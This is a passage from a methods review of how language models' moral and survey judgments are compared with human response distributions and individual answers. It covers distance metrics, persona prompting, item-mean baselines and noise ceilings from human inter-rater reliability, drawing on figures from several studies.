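A perfect model scores 100 and the even guess scores 0. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored highest, at 40.8, and ten models scored below 0. In the six-scenario example, the even guess has an average TVD of 0.33, so Model A scores 50, Model B 65 and Model C 10.

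### Verdicts on 1,618 real dilemmas

Russo and colleagues applied the simple gap to dilemmas from a Reddit forum. They started with 22,451 posts from the second half of 2024 and kept two of the forum's five verdicts, which made up 98.6% of the comments, coding them as "acceptable" and "unacceptable". GPT-4o-mini rewrote each post without the forum's typical framing. The researchers then asked it three times whether the rewrite still resembled a forum post, and kept the 7.2% of dilemmas that it never flagged. The remaining 1,618 are spread almost evenly across five bands of consensus, from 50–60% agreement to 90–100%.

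The posts were rewritten to stop models from recalling the forum's verdicts or favoring the narrator. On the original posts, the models' KL divergence from people was 0.12 when more than 90% of commenters backed the narrator, but above 0.35 when more than 90% condemned the narrator. On the rewritten posts, the figures were 0.12 and 0.14.

In a check with 100 people, readers of the two versions gave mostly the same answers to questions about the facts, but the check did not test whether they would reach the same moral verdict. Forum users had judged the original posts and the models judged the rewrites, so any change that made an act look better or worse could have added to the gap.

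The researchers tested ten models at two temperatures. Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses its words, and at 0 the model gives nearly the same answer every time. They also added personas to GPT-style prompts, based either on ages and genders that commenters had stated or on traits inferred from their other Reddit activity. They then pooled all the models' verdicts into a "council".

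| Source of verdicts | Average gap, temperature 0 | Average gap, temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Council of models | 0.29 | 0.22 |
| o1 | 0.29 | 0.23 |
| o3-mini | 0.30 | 0.24 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.34 | 0.25 |
| Personas, inferred traits | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| Personas, stated traits | 0.34 | 0.29 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.34 | 0.29 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.41 | 0.29 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.36 | 0.31 |
| Qwen 1.5 72B | 0.34 | 0.31 |
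| Mistral Large | 0.36 | 0.32 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.38 | 0.33 |
| DBRX Instruct | 0.38 | 0.34 |

Sampling noise cannot explain these gaps. With about 32 human and 32 model verdicts per dilemma, noise alone would produce an average distance of about 0.10 on an evenly split dilemma and less on others.

Two simple baselines make these gaps less impressive. Because consensus is spread evenly between 50% and 100%, a program that always gave the majority verdict would have an average gap of about 0.25, as would one that ignored the dilemma and answered "acceptable" exactly half the time. GPT-4o-mini's gap of 0.25 at temperature 1 is therefore no better than an even guess. On the metric used in SimBench, it would score 0, the council 12, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet −16.

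However, the average hides differences between divided and clear dilemmas. The even guess has a gap of about 0.05 on the most divided dilemmas and 0.45 on the clearest, while the models had larger gaps on divided dilemmas than on clear ones. In the band nearest an even split, the average gap was about 0.30 for the council and 0.34 for the GPT models. On a dilemma that splits people exactly in half, a gap of 0.34 means a model gives one of the two verdicts about 84% of the time.

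If a model always sides with the majority, its gap equals the size of the minority, so the gap inevitably grows as consensus falls. The pattern shows that models vary their verdicts too little on divided dilemmas, but not that they understand these dilemmas less well. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) found the same pattern in 25 models that chose between two responses, such as an empathetic one and a detached one. When people split evenly, many models had a gap close to 0.5, the largest possible.

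An earlier version of the paper by Russo and colleagues adds that models usually chose "acceptable" on divided dilemmas. It is unclear whether this made them more lenient than the forum, because the two versions contradict each other on the human verdicts. The earlier version reports that 63% of them supported the narrator, while the later one reports that 63% condemned the narrator.

The training that turns a text predictor into an assistant may help explain the narrow range of verdicts. Hu and colleagues compared 13 models before and after this training. The training raised scores by up to 40 points on questions where people largely agreed, but lowered them on the most divisive ones. The comparison isn't clean, because the researchers took token probabilities from the versions from before this training but asked the later versions to state percentages. Even so, the benefit of training fell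 almost linearly as human disagreement rose, with a correlation of −0.94.

### Widening the range of verdicts

Russo and colleagues also sorted the values, such as autonomy and honesty, that people and models mentioned in the reasons for their verdicts into 60 categories. The models' ten most common values made up 81.6% of their mentions, while people's ten most common values made up 35.2% of theirs.

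To widen the models' range, the researchers estimated how often people invoke each value when discussing a given topic. For every query, they drew a random profile of values from these estimates and told the model to judge the dilemma by that profile. The average gap fell from 22 percentage points for the council to 8. On 300 new dilemmas not used to build the list of values, it fell from 24 to 11. Profiles based on six broad moral foundations did not improve the results, so random variation in the prompt is not enough by itself.

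The reported improvement on the most divided dilemmas, from a gap of 31 points to 5, is harder to accept. Even if a model's probability of answering "acceptable" equalled the human share exactly, the share among 32 sampled answers would typically differ from it by about 7 points on an evenly split dilemma. A gap of 5 points would make sense if the researchers had averaged the shares across dilemmas before subtracting, but their formula takes the difference for each dilemma separately. The improvement is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

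### Different ways to ask for a distribution

All these gaps come from repeated sampling, and other methods can give very different distances for the same model.

Meister and colleagues told models the probability that a biased coin would land heads and asked them to simulate a flip. The probabilities the models assigned to "H" and "T" were far from the given odds, but the models came much closer when they wrote out 30 flips in a row or stated the odds in words.

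On surveys of political opinions, global values and interest in books, GPT-4's average total variation distance (TVD) from the human answers was 0.55 when researchers used its token probabilities, 0.28 when it wrote a sequence of 30 answers, and 0.23 when it stated percentages. A uniform guess scored 0.36, so a study that used only token probabilities would have concluded that GPT-4 was worse than guessing.

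Dillion and colleagues compared five methods on their 144 moral scenarios:

- Repeated sampling: the model rates each scenario 500 times at temperature 1.
- Stated proportions: the model estimates the share of people who would choose each of the nine ratings.
- Mean and SD: the model estimates the mean and standard deviation of the human ratings, and the researchers draw a bell curve from them, cut off at the ends of the scale.
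- Expanded description: the model also estimates the curve's asymmetry, the weight of its tails and whether it has two peaks.
- Hybrid: the researchers average the stated proportions with the bell curve.

The first number in each cell of the table is the average TVD and the second is the average EMD in scale points.

| Method | GPT-5 | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-3.5-turbo | Qwen-3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
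| Repeated sampling | 0.54 / 1.10 | 0.61 / 1.18 | 0.65 / 1.43 | 0.63 / 1.16 |
| Stated proportions | 0.27 / 0.61 | 0.38 / 1.13 | 0.47 / 1.61 | 0.55 / 1.92 |
| Mean and SD | 0.30 / 0.65 | 0.34 / 0.79 | 0.32 / 0.72 | 0.37 / 1.02 |
| Expanded description | 0.40 / 0.74 | 0.46 / 1.00 | 0.46 / 0.82 | 0.43 / 0.86 |
| Hybrid | 0.27 / 0.61 | 0.31 / 0.81 | 0.35 / 1.03 | 0.39 / 1.15 |

Stated proportions halved GPT-5's TVD, from 0.54 to 0.27, but worked much less well for the other models. GPT-3.5-turbo did best with the mean and SD, and came far closer to people that way than GPT-5 did with repeated sampling, so the method matters more than the model here.

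The best method also depends on the metric. Qwen's best TVD came from the mean and SD, but its best EMD came from the expanded description. Qwen gave usable proportions for only 81 scenarios, and on those its proportions did better than repeated sampling by 0.07 on TVD but worse by 0.83 points on EMD. Dividing EMD by TVD in the table helps explain this, because it gives the average distance that misplaced ratings would have to move to match people's. That distance was about 3.5 points for stated proportions and 1.8 for repeated sampling. Qwen's repeated ratings formed a narrow cluster near people's ratings, while its stated proportions overlapped more with people's but put some of the remainder far away.

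Of the four models, Qwen had the smallest mean squared error when it gave its own ratings, but the largest distance by both metrics when it estimated proportions.

The mean-and-SD method succeeded partly because of the items tested. A bell curve suits an act that most people rate similarly, but not one that splits them into two groups. The ratings of the woman who reported her brother have a mean of −0.6 and an SD of 2.8. A bell curve with these values peaks between −1 and 0, where none of the five raters placed her act. The expanded description can represent two peaks, but it was less accurate on average for all three OpenAI models.

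On the moral scenarios, repeated sampling involved more questions than the other methods, and the model gave its own rating instead of answering about a sample of people. The family-values survey comes closer to separating these two differences because the model had to answer each repeated question as one randomly selected participant. With 500 such answers, GPT-4.1's TVD from the pooled international results was 0.52, compared with 0.13 for stated proportions. Llama-3.3-70B's was 0.55, compared with 0.24. Asking the model to act as a random person was therefore not enough to make its answers vary as people's do. Giving Llama the demographic details of real participants reduced its TVD to 0.37.

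A prompt's wording can change a model's answers even when the method stays the same. Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Prompting from the bench*, asked models about 138 insurance disputes in nine ways. Compared with a plain yes-or-no question, the most disruptive wording shifted GPT-4's probabilities by a JSD of 0.56. The questions were about the meaning of contracts, and some wordings contained double negatives that people would find confusing too. In Galarnyk and colleagues' test of social and moral rules, explaining the answer options in a table cut GPT-3.5 Turbo's average error on one set of rules from 1.73 steps to 0.61.

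### A respondent or a forecaster

The methods also test different abilities. Repeated sampling tests whether the model's own answers vary as people's do, while stated proportions test whether it can predict how a population will answer. Suppose 1,000 people describe scenario 3 to a model that correctly predicts a 60–40 split but tells all of them the act is acceptable. Its forecast has a TVD of 0, but its verdicts have a TVD of 0.4. A good forecast therefore doesn't show that a model's own verdicts are spread like people's.

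The model's forecast of human ratings matters most to a psychologist who wants to know which scenarios will divide participants. GPT-5 was moderately good at predicting this division. Its estimates of the SD of human ratings correlated at 0.53 with the actual SDs, compared with 0.35 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.32 for GPT-3.5-turbo. GPT-5's stated confidence was useless for predicting errors in its average ratings, but it was lower on scenarios where its stated proportions were further off (a correlation of −0.39 with TVD).

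People are not especially good forecasters either. When Meister and colleagues asked crowd workers to estimate how groups had answered the surveys about opinions and books, the estimates had an average TVD of 0.25, compared with 0.20 for GPT-4's stated percentages. The researchers did not find GPT-4's lower error very encouraging, since no one would replace a survey with participants' guesses about one another.

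A large distance under repeated sampling is harder to interpret as a measure of a model's moral judgment. A population's answers vary mainly because people hold different views, and each person may be consistent. One person who answered the same question 32 times would probably give the same verdict nearly every time, and would be as far from a 60–40 population as Model A is. The distance is good evidence against using one model's repeated answers in place of a sample of people, but it does not imply that a model should give users opposite verdicts at random. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* leaves open how a model should behave when people disagree.

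A model can also acknowledge disagreement within a single answer. Russo and colleagues combined several value profiles into one explanation and showed it to 100 people next to an ordinary one. On a seven-point scale, participants rated the combined explanation higher for reflecting several reasonable views (4.46 against 4.11), though they preferred it overall in only 51.6% of comparisons. A distance between verdict shares would not measure this difference, because it compares only the verdicts, not the explanations.

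## Predicting what individual participants will say

A model can match a response distribution exactly and still mispredict most of the individual raters. In scenario 3 of the six-scenario example, six of the ten raters call the act acceptable. A model that predicts six approvals has a total variation distance of 0. But if it assigns those approvals to the four raters who reject the act and to only two of the six who accept it, eight of its ten predictions are wrong.

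To test individual prediction, researchers use persona prompting, in which the model is given a description of a participant, and compare its answer to each item with that person's own answer. The description can be a few demographic facts, the person's answers to other questions or the transcript of a long interview. Some teams use the same prompts to estimate a population's response distribution, in which case the model's answers don't have to match person by person.

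### What a single answer is made of

An answer can differ from the item mean because the person is generally harsh or lenient, or because of something particular to that person and that item. The table separates these two effects for four of the earlier ratings of the cashier who pockets a coin and the woman who reports her brother.

| | Item mean | General leaning | Particular to this rater and item | Rating |
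|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1, cashier | −0.6 | +1.1 | −1.5 | −1 |
| Rater 1, sister | −0.6 | +1.1 | +1.5 | +2 |
| Rater 4, cashier | −0.6 | −1.4 | +2.0 | 0 |
| Rater 4, sister | −0.6 | −1.4 | −2.0 | −4 |

Rater 4 is 0.6 points above the item mean for the cashier and 3.4 below it for the sister, so on average Rater 4 is 1.4 points harsher than the group. Each rating is 2.0 points away from what that average would predict. The difference might reflect a strong belief in family loyalty, or Rater 4 might have misread the question. Researchers can separate lasting views from noise only by asking the same people again.

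### Correlations that item means can produce

Suppose a researcher pools every pair of predicted and actual answers and calculates one correlation. The variance of the actual answers is the variance between item means plus the variance of people's answers around those means. A program that predicts the item mean for every participant gets

r = √(between-item variance / (between-item variance + within-item variance))

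With a between-item variance of 4 and a within-item variance of 2, the program achieves an r of √(4 / 6), or 0.82, without information about any participant. If it could also predict a tenth of the within-item variance, r would rise only to 0.84.

Such a program can score even higher on moral scenarios. The human means of the 30 original scenarios in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* have an SD of 2.89, and Dillion and colleagues found that people's ratings within each scenario had an SD of 1.30 on average. Predicting the item mean for everyone would therefore produce a pooled correlation of about 0.91.

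Calculating a separate correlation across items for each participant doesn't help. A participant's general leaning shifts all their ratings equally, so it doesn't affect the correlation, and the item means look like slightly better predictors. If leanings account for 0.5 of the within-item variance of 2, the typical correlation rises from 0.82 to √(4 / 5.5), or 0.85.

Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, calculated such correlations for 1,567 participants in a collection of social science studies. GPT-4.1's predictions, based on a detailed record of each person's earlier survey answers, had an average correlation of 0.35. Using the other participants' mean answer as the prediction gave an average of 0.42.

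Match rates have the same weakness. In the six-scenario example, suppose we use each model's more frequent verdict on a scenario as its prediction for all ten raters. Model A's prediction matches a randomly chosen rater 83% of the time, Model B's 77% and Model C's 50%. Model A always predicts the majority verdict, so no model that makes the same prediction for every rater on a scenario can score above 83%. To do better, a model would have to identify the one dissenter in scenario 2 or some of the four in scenario 3.

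### Scores that depend on the person

The simplest remedy is to calculate the correlation across people within each item, then average over items. The item mean is the same for everyone within an item, so it can't affect the correlation. A closely related score subtracts the human item mean from both the prediction and the answer, pools the deviations across items, and squares their correlation. Ahn and colleagues call this de-meaned R².

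These scores ignore some errors, as every correlation does, so it also helps to measure the improvement over the item-mean baseline:

improvement = 1 − (MSE of the model / MSE of the baseline)

The two scores can disagree, because a model can have a higher MSE than the baseline even when its predictions contain some information about individuals. In the example with a within-item variance of 2, the baseline's MSE is 2. Suppose a model gets every item mean right, its predictions vary across people as much as their real answers do, and its within-item correlation is 0.2. Its MSE is 2 + 2 − 2 × 0.2 × 2, or 3.2, which is 60% worse than the baseline. If a researcher shrinks the model's predicted deviations from the item means to a fifth of their size, the MSE falls to 1.92, which is 4% better than the baseline.

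A fair item-mean baseline must leave out the target person's own answer, but it still uses other people's answers to the same question, which the model usually doesn't have. A model that comes close to this baseline may therefore still be useful for new questions, which have no answers to average. But that usefulness comes from predicting averages. To find out what the personal details add, a researcher can run the same model with an empty description and compare the scores.

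### Llama and 16,000 survey participants

For their persona test on the family-values survey, Dillion and colleagues sampled 500 participants from each of the 32 countries. They gave Llama-3.3-70B seven facts about each participant, including education, employment and whether the person lived in a town or the countryside. They prompted the model to role-play that participant and to infer conservatively where information was missing.

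Across 547,419 pairs of answers, the correlation was 0.28 and the MSE was 1.84. The average correlation within participants was also 0.28. Both correlations include differences between item means, and the study reports no correlation across people within an item.

The published figures allow an estimate of how well each question's average answer alone could predict individual answers. The correlation, the MSE, the average error (−0.23) and the slope of the line that predicts people's answers from Llama's (0.37) imply that the human answers have a variance of about 1.56. The question averages have a variance of about 0.23 when all countries are pooled and about 0.41 when each country has its own average. All rows of this table except the last are estimates from those figures.

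| Prediction for each participant | r | MSE |
|---|---|---|
| One overall average for every question | none | 1.56 |
| The question's actual average, all countries | 0.38 | 1.33 |
| The question's actual average in the participant's country | 0.51 | 1.15 |
| GPT-4.1's estimate of that country average | 0.31 | 1.58 |
| Llama's estimate of that country average | 0.26 | 1.49 |
| Llama's answer in the role of the participant | 0.28 | 1.84 |

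Differences between the questions' average answers could produce the entire 0.28 correlation, or a higher one. Llama's own estimates of the country averages, which use no personal detail except the country, would have correlated with individual answers almost as well as its role-played answers did, and their error would have been much smaller. The role-played answers have a higher MSE than predicting the same number for every participant on every question.

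Much of the extra error arises because the answers are too spread out, as GPT-4.1's estimates of the country averages were. Llama's role-played answers have an SD of about 0.95. The best possible rescaling would lower their MSE to about 1.43, compared with 1.46 for its rescaled country averages. The demographic facts may therefore have helped a little, but these figures can't show that they did.

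Llama also predicted individuals poorly in some countries where it estimated averages well. Of the 32 countries, India and South Africa had the smallest errors for averages (0.15 and 0.16), but India had the largest error for individuals (2.58) and South Africa the fifth largest (2.12). This is likely because people in those countries disagreed more with one another, which would make individuals harder to predict without making averages harder to estimate.

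### Richer descriptions and the item-mean baseline

Models might make better predictions if they had more than seven demographic facts about each person. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) tested this with people who had already answered more than 500 questions about their personality, economic preferences, reasoning and background. The researchers put each person's answers into a model's prompt to create a "digital twin". They then ran 19 new studies with the people and their twins, covering 164 outcomes on topics such as fairness, politics, privacy and hiring algorithms.

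| Description | Accuracy | Average correlation within an outcome |
|---|---|---|
| All earlier answers | 74.8% | 0.20 |
| Demographic facts only | 74.6% | 0.15 |
| Empty | 73.4% | 0.08 |
| Random answers, no model | 62.9% | 0.00 |

Accuracy here is 1 minus the average absolute error, measured as a share of the scale. The three descriptions have nearly the same accuracy but different correlations. The correlation is also imperfect, because an empty description has no information to distinguish participants and should score zero, but it scored 0.08. This may be because participants in different experimental conditions saw different versions of some questions, so that a single "outcome" contained several item means.

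Ahn and colleagues reanalysed these studies and added the item-mean baseline. They did the same for Twin-2K-500, the survey that supplied the twins' earlier answers; for SocSci210, a collection of 210 social science experiments; and for four political questions from the American National Election Studies (ANES). Accuracy is again based mainly on absolute error, but the exact calculation differs between data sets, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful.

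| Data set | Model | Model's accuracy | Item-mean baseline | De-meaned R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peng's 19 studies | GPT-4.1 | 75.8% | 76.9% | 4.4% |
| Twin-2K-500 | GPT-4.1-mini | 72.7% | 75.6% | 5.3% |
| ANES | GPT-3 | 75.3% | 76.6% | 10.8% |
| SocSci210 | Qwen2.5-14B, trained on 170 of the studies | 71.4% | 73.3% | 1.8% |

The baseline won every time, though by small margins. The models could still have had some information about individuals, and GPT-4.1 did. When Ahn and colleagues randomly reassigned its predictions to other participants in the same study 10,000 times, de-meaned R² never rose above 0.04%, compared with 4.4% for the correct pairing. That signal is weak, since 4.4% corresponds to a correlation of only 0.21.

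Longer descriptions of participants improved predictions in Peng's studies. GPT-4.1's de-meaned R² rose from 0.1% with an empty description to 2.2% with demographic facts and 4.4% with the full record. Other models did no better with the full record. GPT-5, DeepSeek, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3 Pro scored between 2.2% and 3.4%.

Randomness probably explains only part of why people's answers are hard to predict. Participants in Twin-2K-500 answered some questions twice, about four weeks apart, and Ahn and colleagues estimate that 61% of the variance around the item means was stable. People's general leanings made up 6 percentage points of that, and the other 55 were particular to a person and a question. GPT-4.1-mini recovered about a third of the general leanings but only a tenth of the question-specific part. A participant's own earlier answer to the same question recovered 58% of the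 question-specific part.

The records also contained more information than the models extracted. Ridge regression, a standard statistical method, used the same records to predict people's deviations with a de-meaned R² of 9.0% in Peng's studies and 15.4% in Twin-2K-500. It had the advantage of learning from other participants' answers to each target question, but its performance shows that missing information is only part of the problem.

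In Peng's studies, training GPT-4.1 on human answers raised the typical spread of its predictions for an item from 63% of the human spread to 93%. Judged by spread alone, this would have looked like an improvement, but the model's recovery of the question-specific part fell from 4.3 points of the variance around the item means to 1.7.

Ahn and colleagues don't report a separate result for moral items. The closest items are ten Twin-2K-500 questions about whether participants themselves support various policies. GPT-4.1-mini's recovery of the question-specific part was 13.4 points on these questions and 0.4 on the 29 questions outside the policy task, although the two sets had similar amounts of stable signal. Results also varied widely across the ANES questions, where GPT-3's predictions explained 21% of the variance in ideology and 19% in party identification, but only 0.05% in patriotism.

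Individuals' moral judgments may therefore be much easier to predict when they follow party lines than when they concern a cashier and a coin. Applying the overall 5% to either kind would be a mistake.

Few studies make this comparison. Ahn and colleagues reviewed 52 empirical papers that favoured using language models in place of human participants. Only six of them scored predictions against each participant's answers to several questions, and none reported an item-mean baseline. The studies they cite that do report within-item correlations found low values, with a median of 0.03 in one and averages from 0.08 to 0.29 in another.

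### Interviews with 1,052 people

*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) provides the strongest evidence that rich personal data helps predict what individuals will say. An AI interviewer spent about two hours with each of 1,052 American adults, discussing their life stories and their views on society. The participants then answered questions from the General Social Survey (GSS), a long-running US survey of attitudes and backgrounds, and answered them again two weeks later.

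The 2024 version of the study, which used GPT-4o, became known for finding that agents built from the interviews were 85% accurate. This was a normalised accuracy, meaning the rate at which the agents matched participants' answers divided by the rate at which participants matched their own answers two weeks later. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) warns against reading it as a raw agreement rate, and reports about 70% for agents built from demographic facts alone.

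Park and colleagues have since rerun the simulations with Claude Opus 5.5 and added simple baselines. People matched their own earlier answers 79.5% of the time. Predicting that everyone would give the sample's most common answer to each question was correct 59.3% of the time. The last two columns below are calculated from the published match rates.

| Prediction | Match rate | Normalised accuracy | Share of the gap from 59.3% to 79.5% |
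|---|---|---|---|
| Most common answer for everyone | 59.3% | 75% | 0% |
| Claude, short self-description | 59.7% | 75% | 2% |
| Claude, demographic facts | 60.4% | 76% | 5% |
| Claude, answers to other survey questions | 69.3% | 87% | 50% |
| Claude, interview | 69.4% | 87% | 50% |
| Claude, interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 92% | 67% |

Even the prediction that ignores individuals gets a respectable-looking normalised accuracy of 75%. The effect is even stronger in Twin-2K-500, where Ahn and colleagues calculated a normalised accuracy of 89% for the model and 93% for the item means.

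People's consistency isn't a strict upper limit on a model's accuracy. Someone who calls an act acceptable 60% of the time, at random, will match their own earlier verdict 52% of the time. A model that always predicts "acceptable" for that person will be right 60% of the time, which gives a normalised accuracy of 115% (60/52). The share of the gap is more informative because it measures improvement over what a researcher can achieve without knowing anything about the participant.

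By that measure, demographic facts barely improved Claude's predictions over the common answer, while the interview and survey answers together closed two thirds of the gap between the common answer's accuracy and people's consistency with themselves. In a check with 200 participants, Claude's predictions from demographic facts matched its answers for a generic person 75% of the time and the real person's answers only 61% of the time. With the interview and survey answers, its predictions matched the generic answers 64% of the time and the real person's 73% of the time, which a model that only reproduced item means could not have achieved.

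Several of the researchers co-founded or hold equity in a company that develops such simulations. They designed the study and collected the data before the company was founded, but made the later revisions after it was founded.

The personality results show why it matters how a correlation is calculated. When Claude had only demographic facts, its estimates of participants' five main personality traits had a correlation of 0.73 with their questionnaire scores, but the average error was 0.65 points, the same as predicting the sample average for everyone. Peng and colleagues point out that the 2024 version calculated its correlations across questions within each participant, so differences between the traits' average scores could produce most of the 0.73, even if age, race and gender revealed little about who was anxious or outgoing. Giving Claude the interview and survey answers reduced the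 error to 0.47, compared with 0.30 when participants retook the questionnaire.

Personal data didn't help Claude predict choices in the economic games, in which participants decided how much real money to share with, or entrust to, another person. On a scale from 0 to 1, Claude's average error was 0.27 with demographic facts and 0.29 with the interview and survey answers. Predicting the average choice for everyone gave an error of 0.28. When participants were retested, their own choices differed by an average of 0.21, so there was room for better predictions. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may reveal the values people express but not how they act on them when money is at stake.

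### Why the interviews worked better than the twins

Peng's twins had answers to more than 500 questions but were barely more accurate than predictions from demographic facts alone, while Park's simulations gained 12 percentage points. A stronger model probably explains little of this difference, because Qwen3.5-27B, a much smaller open model, matched 69.0% of the GSS answers when given the same interviews and survey answers, without any extra training.

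A better explanation is how closely the personal data related to the questions. Park and colleagues removed GSS questions that duplicated interview questions, but participants still talked about work, religion, family and politics, which the GSS also covers. In their interviews, participants stated the answer to about one in ten of the scored questions and gave a basis for inferring the answer to about four in ten. Participants in Peng's studies answered questions about new situations, for which a personality test or a pricing task offers fewer clues.

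The amount of detail seems to matter less. After Park and colleagues randomly deleted 80% of each interview, the match rate fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%.

Researchers who have other participants' answers to the target questions may not need a language model to predict what someone will say. Decision trees trained on those answers matched 72.6% of the GSS answers, almost the same as Claude's 72.8%, but Claude didn't need anyone else's answers to the target questions.

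Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Plausible but Not Valid*, found a similar result when they gave 37 models the profiles of real Lithuanian employees and scored how well the simulated answers to a workplace questionnaire preserved the patterns in the human data. The best model scored 0.81. A statistical program that imitated the frequencies and correlations in other employees' answers scored 0.82, and the profiled employees' real answers scored 0.89.

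For moral judgments, these results suggest collecting personal data on the values that conflict in the scenarios. An interview about Rater 4's family might explain the −4 for the woman who reported her brother. It would probably be less useful for predicting the 0 for the cashier.

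## How well people agree with each other, and the ceiling this sets

A correlation of 0.75 between a model's ratings and average human ratings may be poor or close to the best possible, depending on how much people disagree and how many of them rated each scenario. The average of ten ratings differs by chance from the average that the whole population would give, and a model can't predict that difference. Researchers therefore need to compare the model's score with a measure of how well people agree with each other. Several such measures exist, and they give different values because two people agree with each other much less than the averages of two groups do.

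### How reliable an average rating is

Suppose ten people rate each scenario from −4 to +4. Their ratings of a scenario have a variance of 1.8 around its population average, the average it would get if everyone rated it. The population averages have a variance of 4 across a wide set of scenarios, from grave wrongs to good deeds, but only 0.25 across a contested set, where they all lie near the middle.

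The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the share of the variance in ratings that comes from real differences between items:

ICC for one rater = between-item variance / (between-item variance + rater variance)

This is 4 / 5.8, or 0.69, on the wide set and 0.25 / 2.05, or 0.12, on the contested set. It is also the correlation to expect between two people's ratings. Averaging ten ratings divides the rater variance by ten:

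ICC for a panel mean = between-item variance / (between-item variance + rater variance / number of raters)

The resulting reliability of the panel mean is 0.96 on the wide set and 0.58 on the contested one. The averages from a second panel of ten people would correlate with the first panel's at about these levels.

Researchers can estimate reliability without individual ratings if they know each item's mean, SD and number of raters. *Visual Affect Analysis* (2026), which compared model and human ratings of the emotions that pictures evoke, did this for one collection. The variance of the published means includes sampling noise, so researchers first subtract the average of SD² / number of raters. If some items have more raters than others, researchers can randomly draw the same number of ratings for each item. *SCRIBE* (2026), a study of word meaning, drew eight per item from the 8 to 20 available.

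Split-half reliability estimates the same quantity from individual ratings. The researcher randomly divides each item's raters into two equal groups, averages each group's ratings, and correlates the two lists of averages across items. Repeating this with many random divisions and averaging the results gives a stable figure. It is too low for the full panel, because a group half the size has twice the noise variance. The Spearman-Brown formula corrects for this:

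reliability of the full panel = 2 × half-panel correlation / (1 + half-panel correlation)

On the contested set, two groups of five correlate at 0.41, and the formula gives 0.82 / 1.41, or 0.58, the same as the ICC. In *SCRIBE*, the two methods gave ceilings that differed by at most 0.005.

*Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* (Parkinson, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports people's ratings of how safe they would feel at the places shown in 494 street photographs, with about seven ratings per photograph. Across 2,000 random splits of the ratings into halves, the two halves had a mean correlation of 0.356, so the averages of all the ratings had a reliability of 0.525.

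Leave-one-out agreement measures how well a typical person agrees with the group. Researchers compute it by correlating each rater's answers with the mean of everyone else's, then averaging the correlations. In a small panel, including the rater's own answers in the mean inflates the correlation. On the contested set, one person's ratings correlate at 0.26 with the mean of the other nine, but at 0.46 with the mean of all ten.

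| Comparison | Wide set | Contested set |
|---|---|---|
| One rater with another | 0.69 | 0.12 |
| One rater with the mean of the other nine | 0.81 | 0.26 |
| Mean of five raters with mean of the other five | 0.92 | 0.41 |
| Mean of ten raters with mean of ten new raters | 0.96 | 0.58 |
| Population average with mean of ten raters | 0.98 | 0.76 |

### The highest correlation a model can expect

The last row of the table is the noise ceiling, the score of a model that predicts every population average exactly. The panel's averages equal the population averages plus noise. The covariance between the two lists is therefore the variance of the population averages, and dividing it by both SDs leaves the SD of the population averages divided by the SD of the panel's averages. This ratio is the square root of the reliability:

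ceiling = √(reliability of the panel mean)

A perfect model would score 0.98 on the wide set and 0.76 on the contested one. Part of any drop in correlation on contested items therefore comes from the human data. Real contested items probably also have larger rater variance. If that variance were 4 instead of 1.8, the ceiling would fall to 0.62.

This drop adds to the effect of range restriction. If a model's ratings correlate at 0.95 with the population averages on the wide set, errors of the same size would give a correlation of 0.61 on the contested set. Human sampling noise would lower the observed correlations to 0.93 and 0.46.

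Adding raters can raise the ceiling. Five raters per scenario are enough for a ceiling of 0.95 on the wide set, but the contested set needs 67. A study that gives every item the same number of raters will therefore measure agreement least precisely on the items people disagree about most.

Moral-judgment studies seldom report such a ceiling for correlations, but readers can often estimate one from the published figures. In the 2026 study by Dillion and colleagues, the average gap of 0.23 points between two halves of the sample implies a ceiling above 0.99, so noise can't explain why GPT-5's correlation was only 0.95 on the changed scenarios. For the 16 good acts in Schröder and colleagues' study, the ceiling is about 0.94, far above GPT-4o-mini's correlation of −0.09.

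Some papers treat the correlation between two human groups as the ceiling, without taking a square root. *The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, 2026) compared model and human ratings of how strongly 751 nouns relate to 14 dimensions, including morality. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, had an average correlation of 0.76. The main text gives a human ceiling of about 0.89, which leaves a clear gap, but the appendix gives 0.78 and describes the strongest models as essentially at the ceiling. The square root of 0.78 is 0.88, so the two figures may be the same reliability before and after taking the root. If so, 0.89 is the ceiling for a perfect model.

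Bafna, MacComas and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?*, avoided part of this problem by giving the model and the human comparison group the same target. Before a survey in the Baltimore area, they registered GPT-4.1's predictions for 22 new questions. They later split the 1,161 respondents in half and tested how well one half and the model each predicted the other half's results. When questions were ranked by how much city and county residents differed, the two halves' rankings correlated at 0.88 and the model's ranking correlated with a half's at 0.82, so the model was nearly as informative for this ranking as asking about 580 people.

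Bafna and colleagues also call the half-to-half correlation an upper limit, but a perfect model could exceed it. For differences between conservatives and liberals, the halves correlated at only 0.35, and GPT-4.1 correlated with the full sample at 0.08. Applying the Spearman-Brown formula to 0.35 and taking the square root gives a ceiling of about 0.72, so a good model could have scored far above 0.08 even though the human ranking was noisy.

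### Comparing a model with one person

A model's ratings often correlate more strongly with a panel mean than a typical person's do. Because averages contain less noise than individual ratings, even a mediocre model can do this, though papers sometimes describe it as better-than-human performance.

Suppose a model's ratings correlate at 0.50 with the population averages on the contested set. Its expected correlation with the ten-person mean is 0.50 × 0.76, or 0.38, where 0.76 is the ceiling for the model's score. This is higher than the typical rater's 0.26, so the model predicts the population averages better than one person's rating does. It predicts them less well than the average of three people's ratings, which would correlate with them at 0.54.

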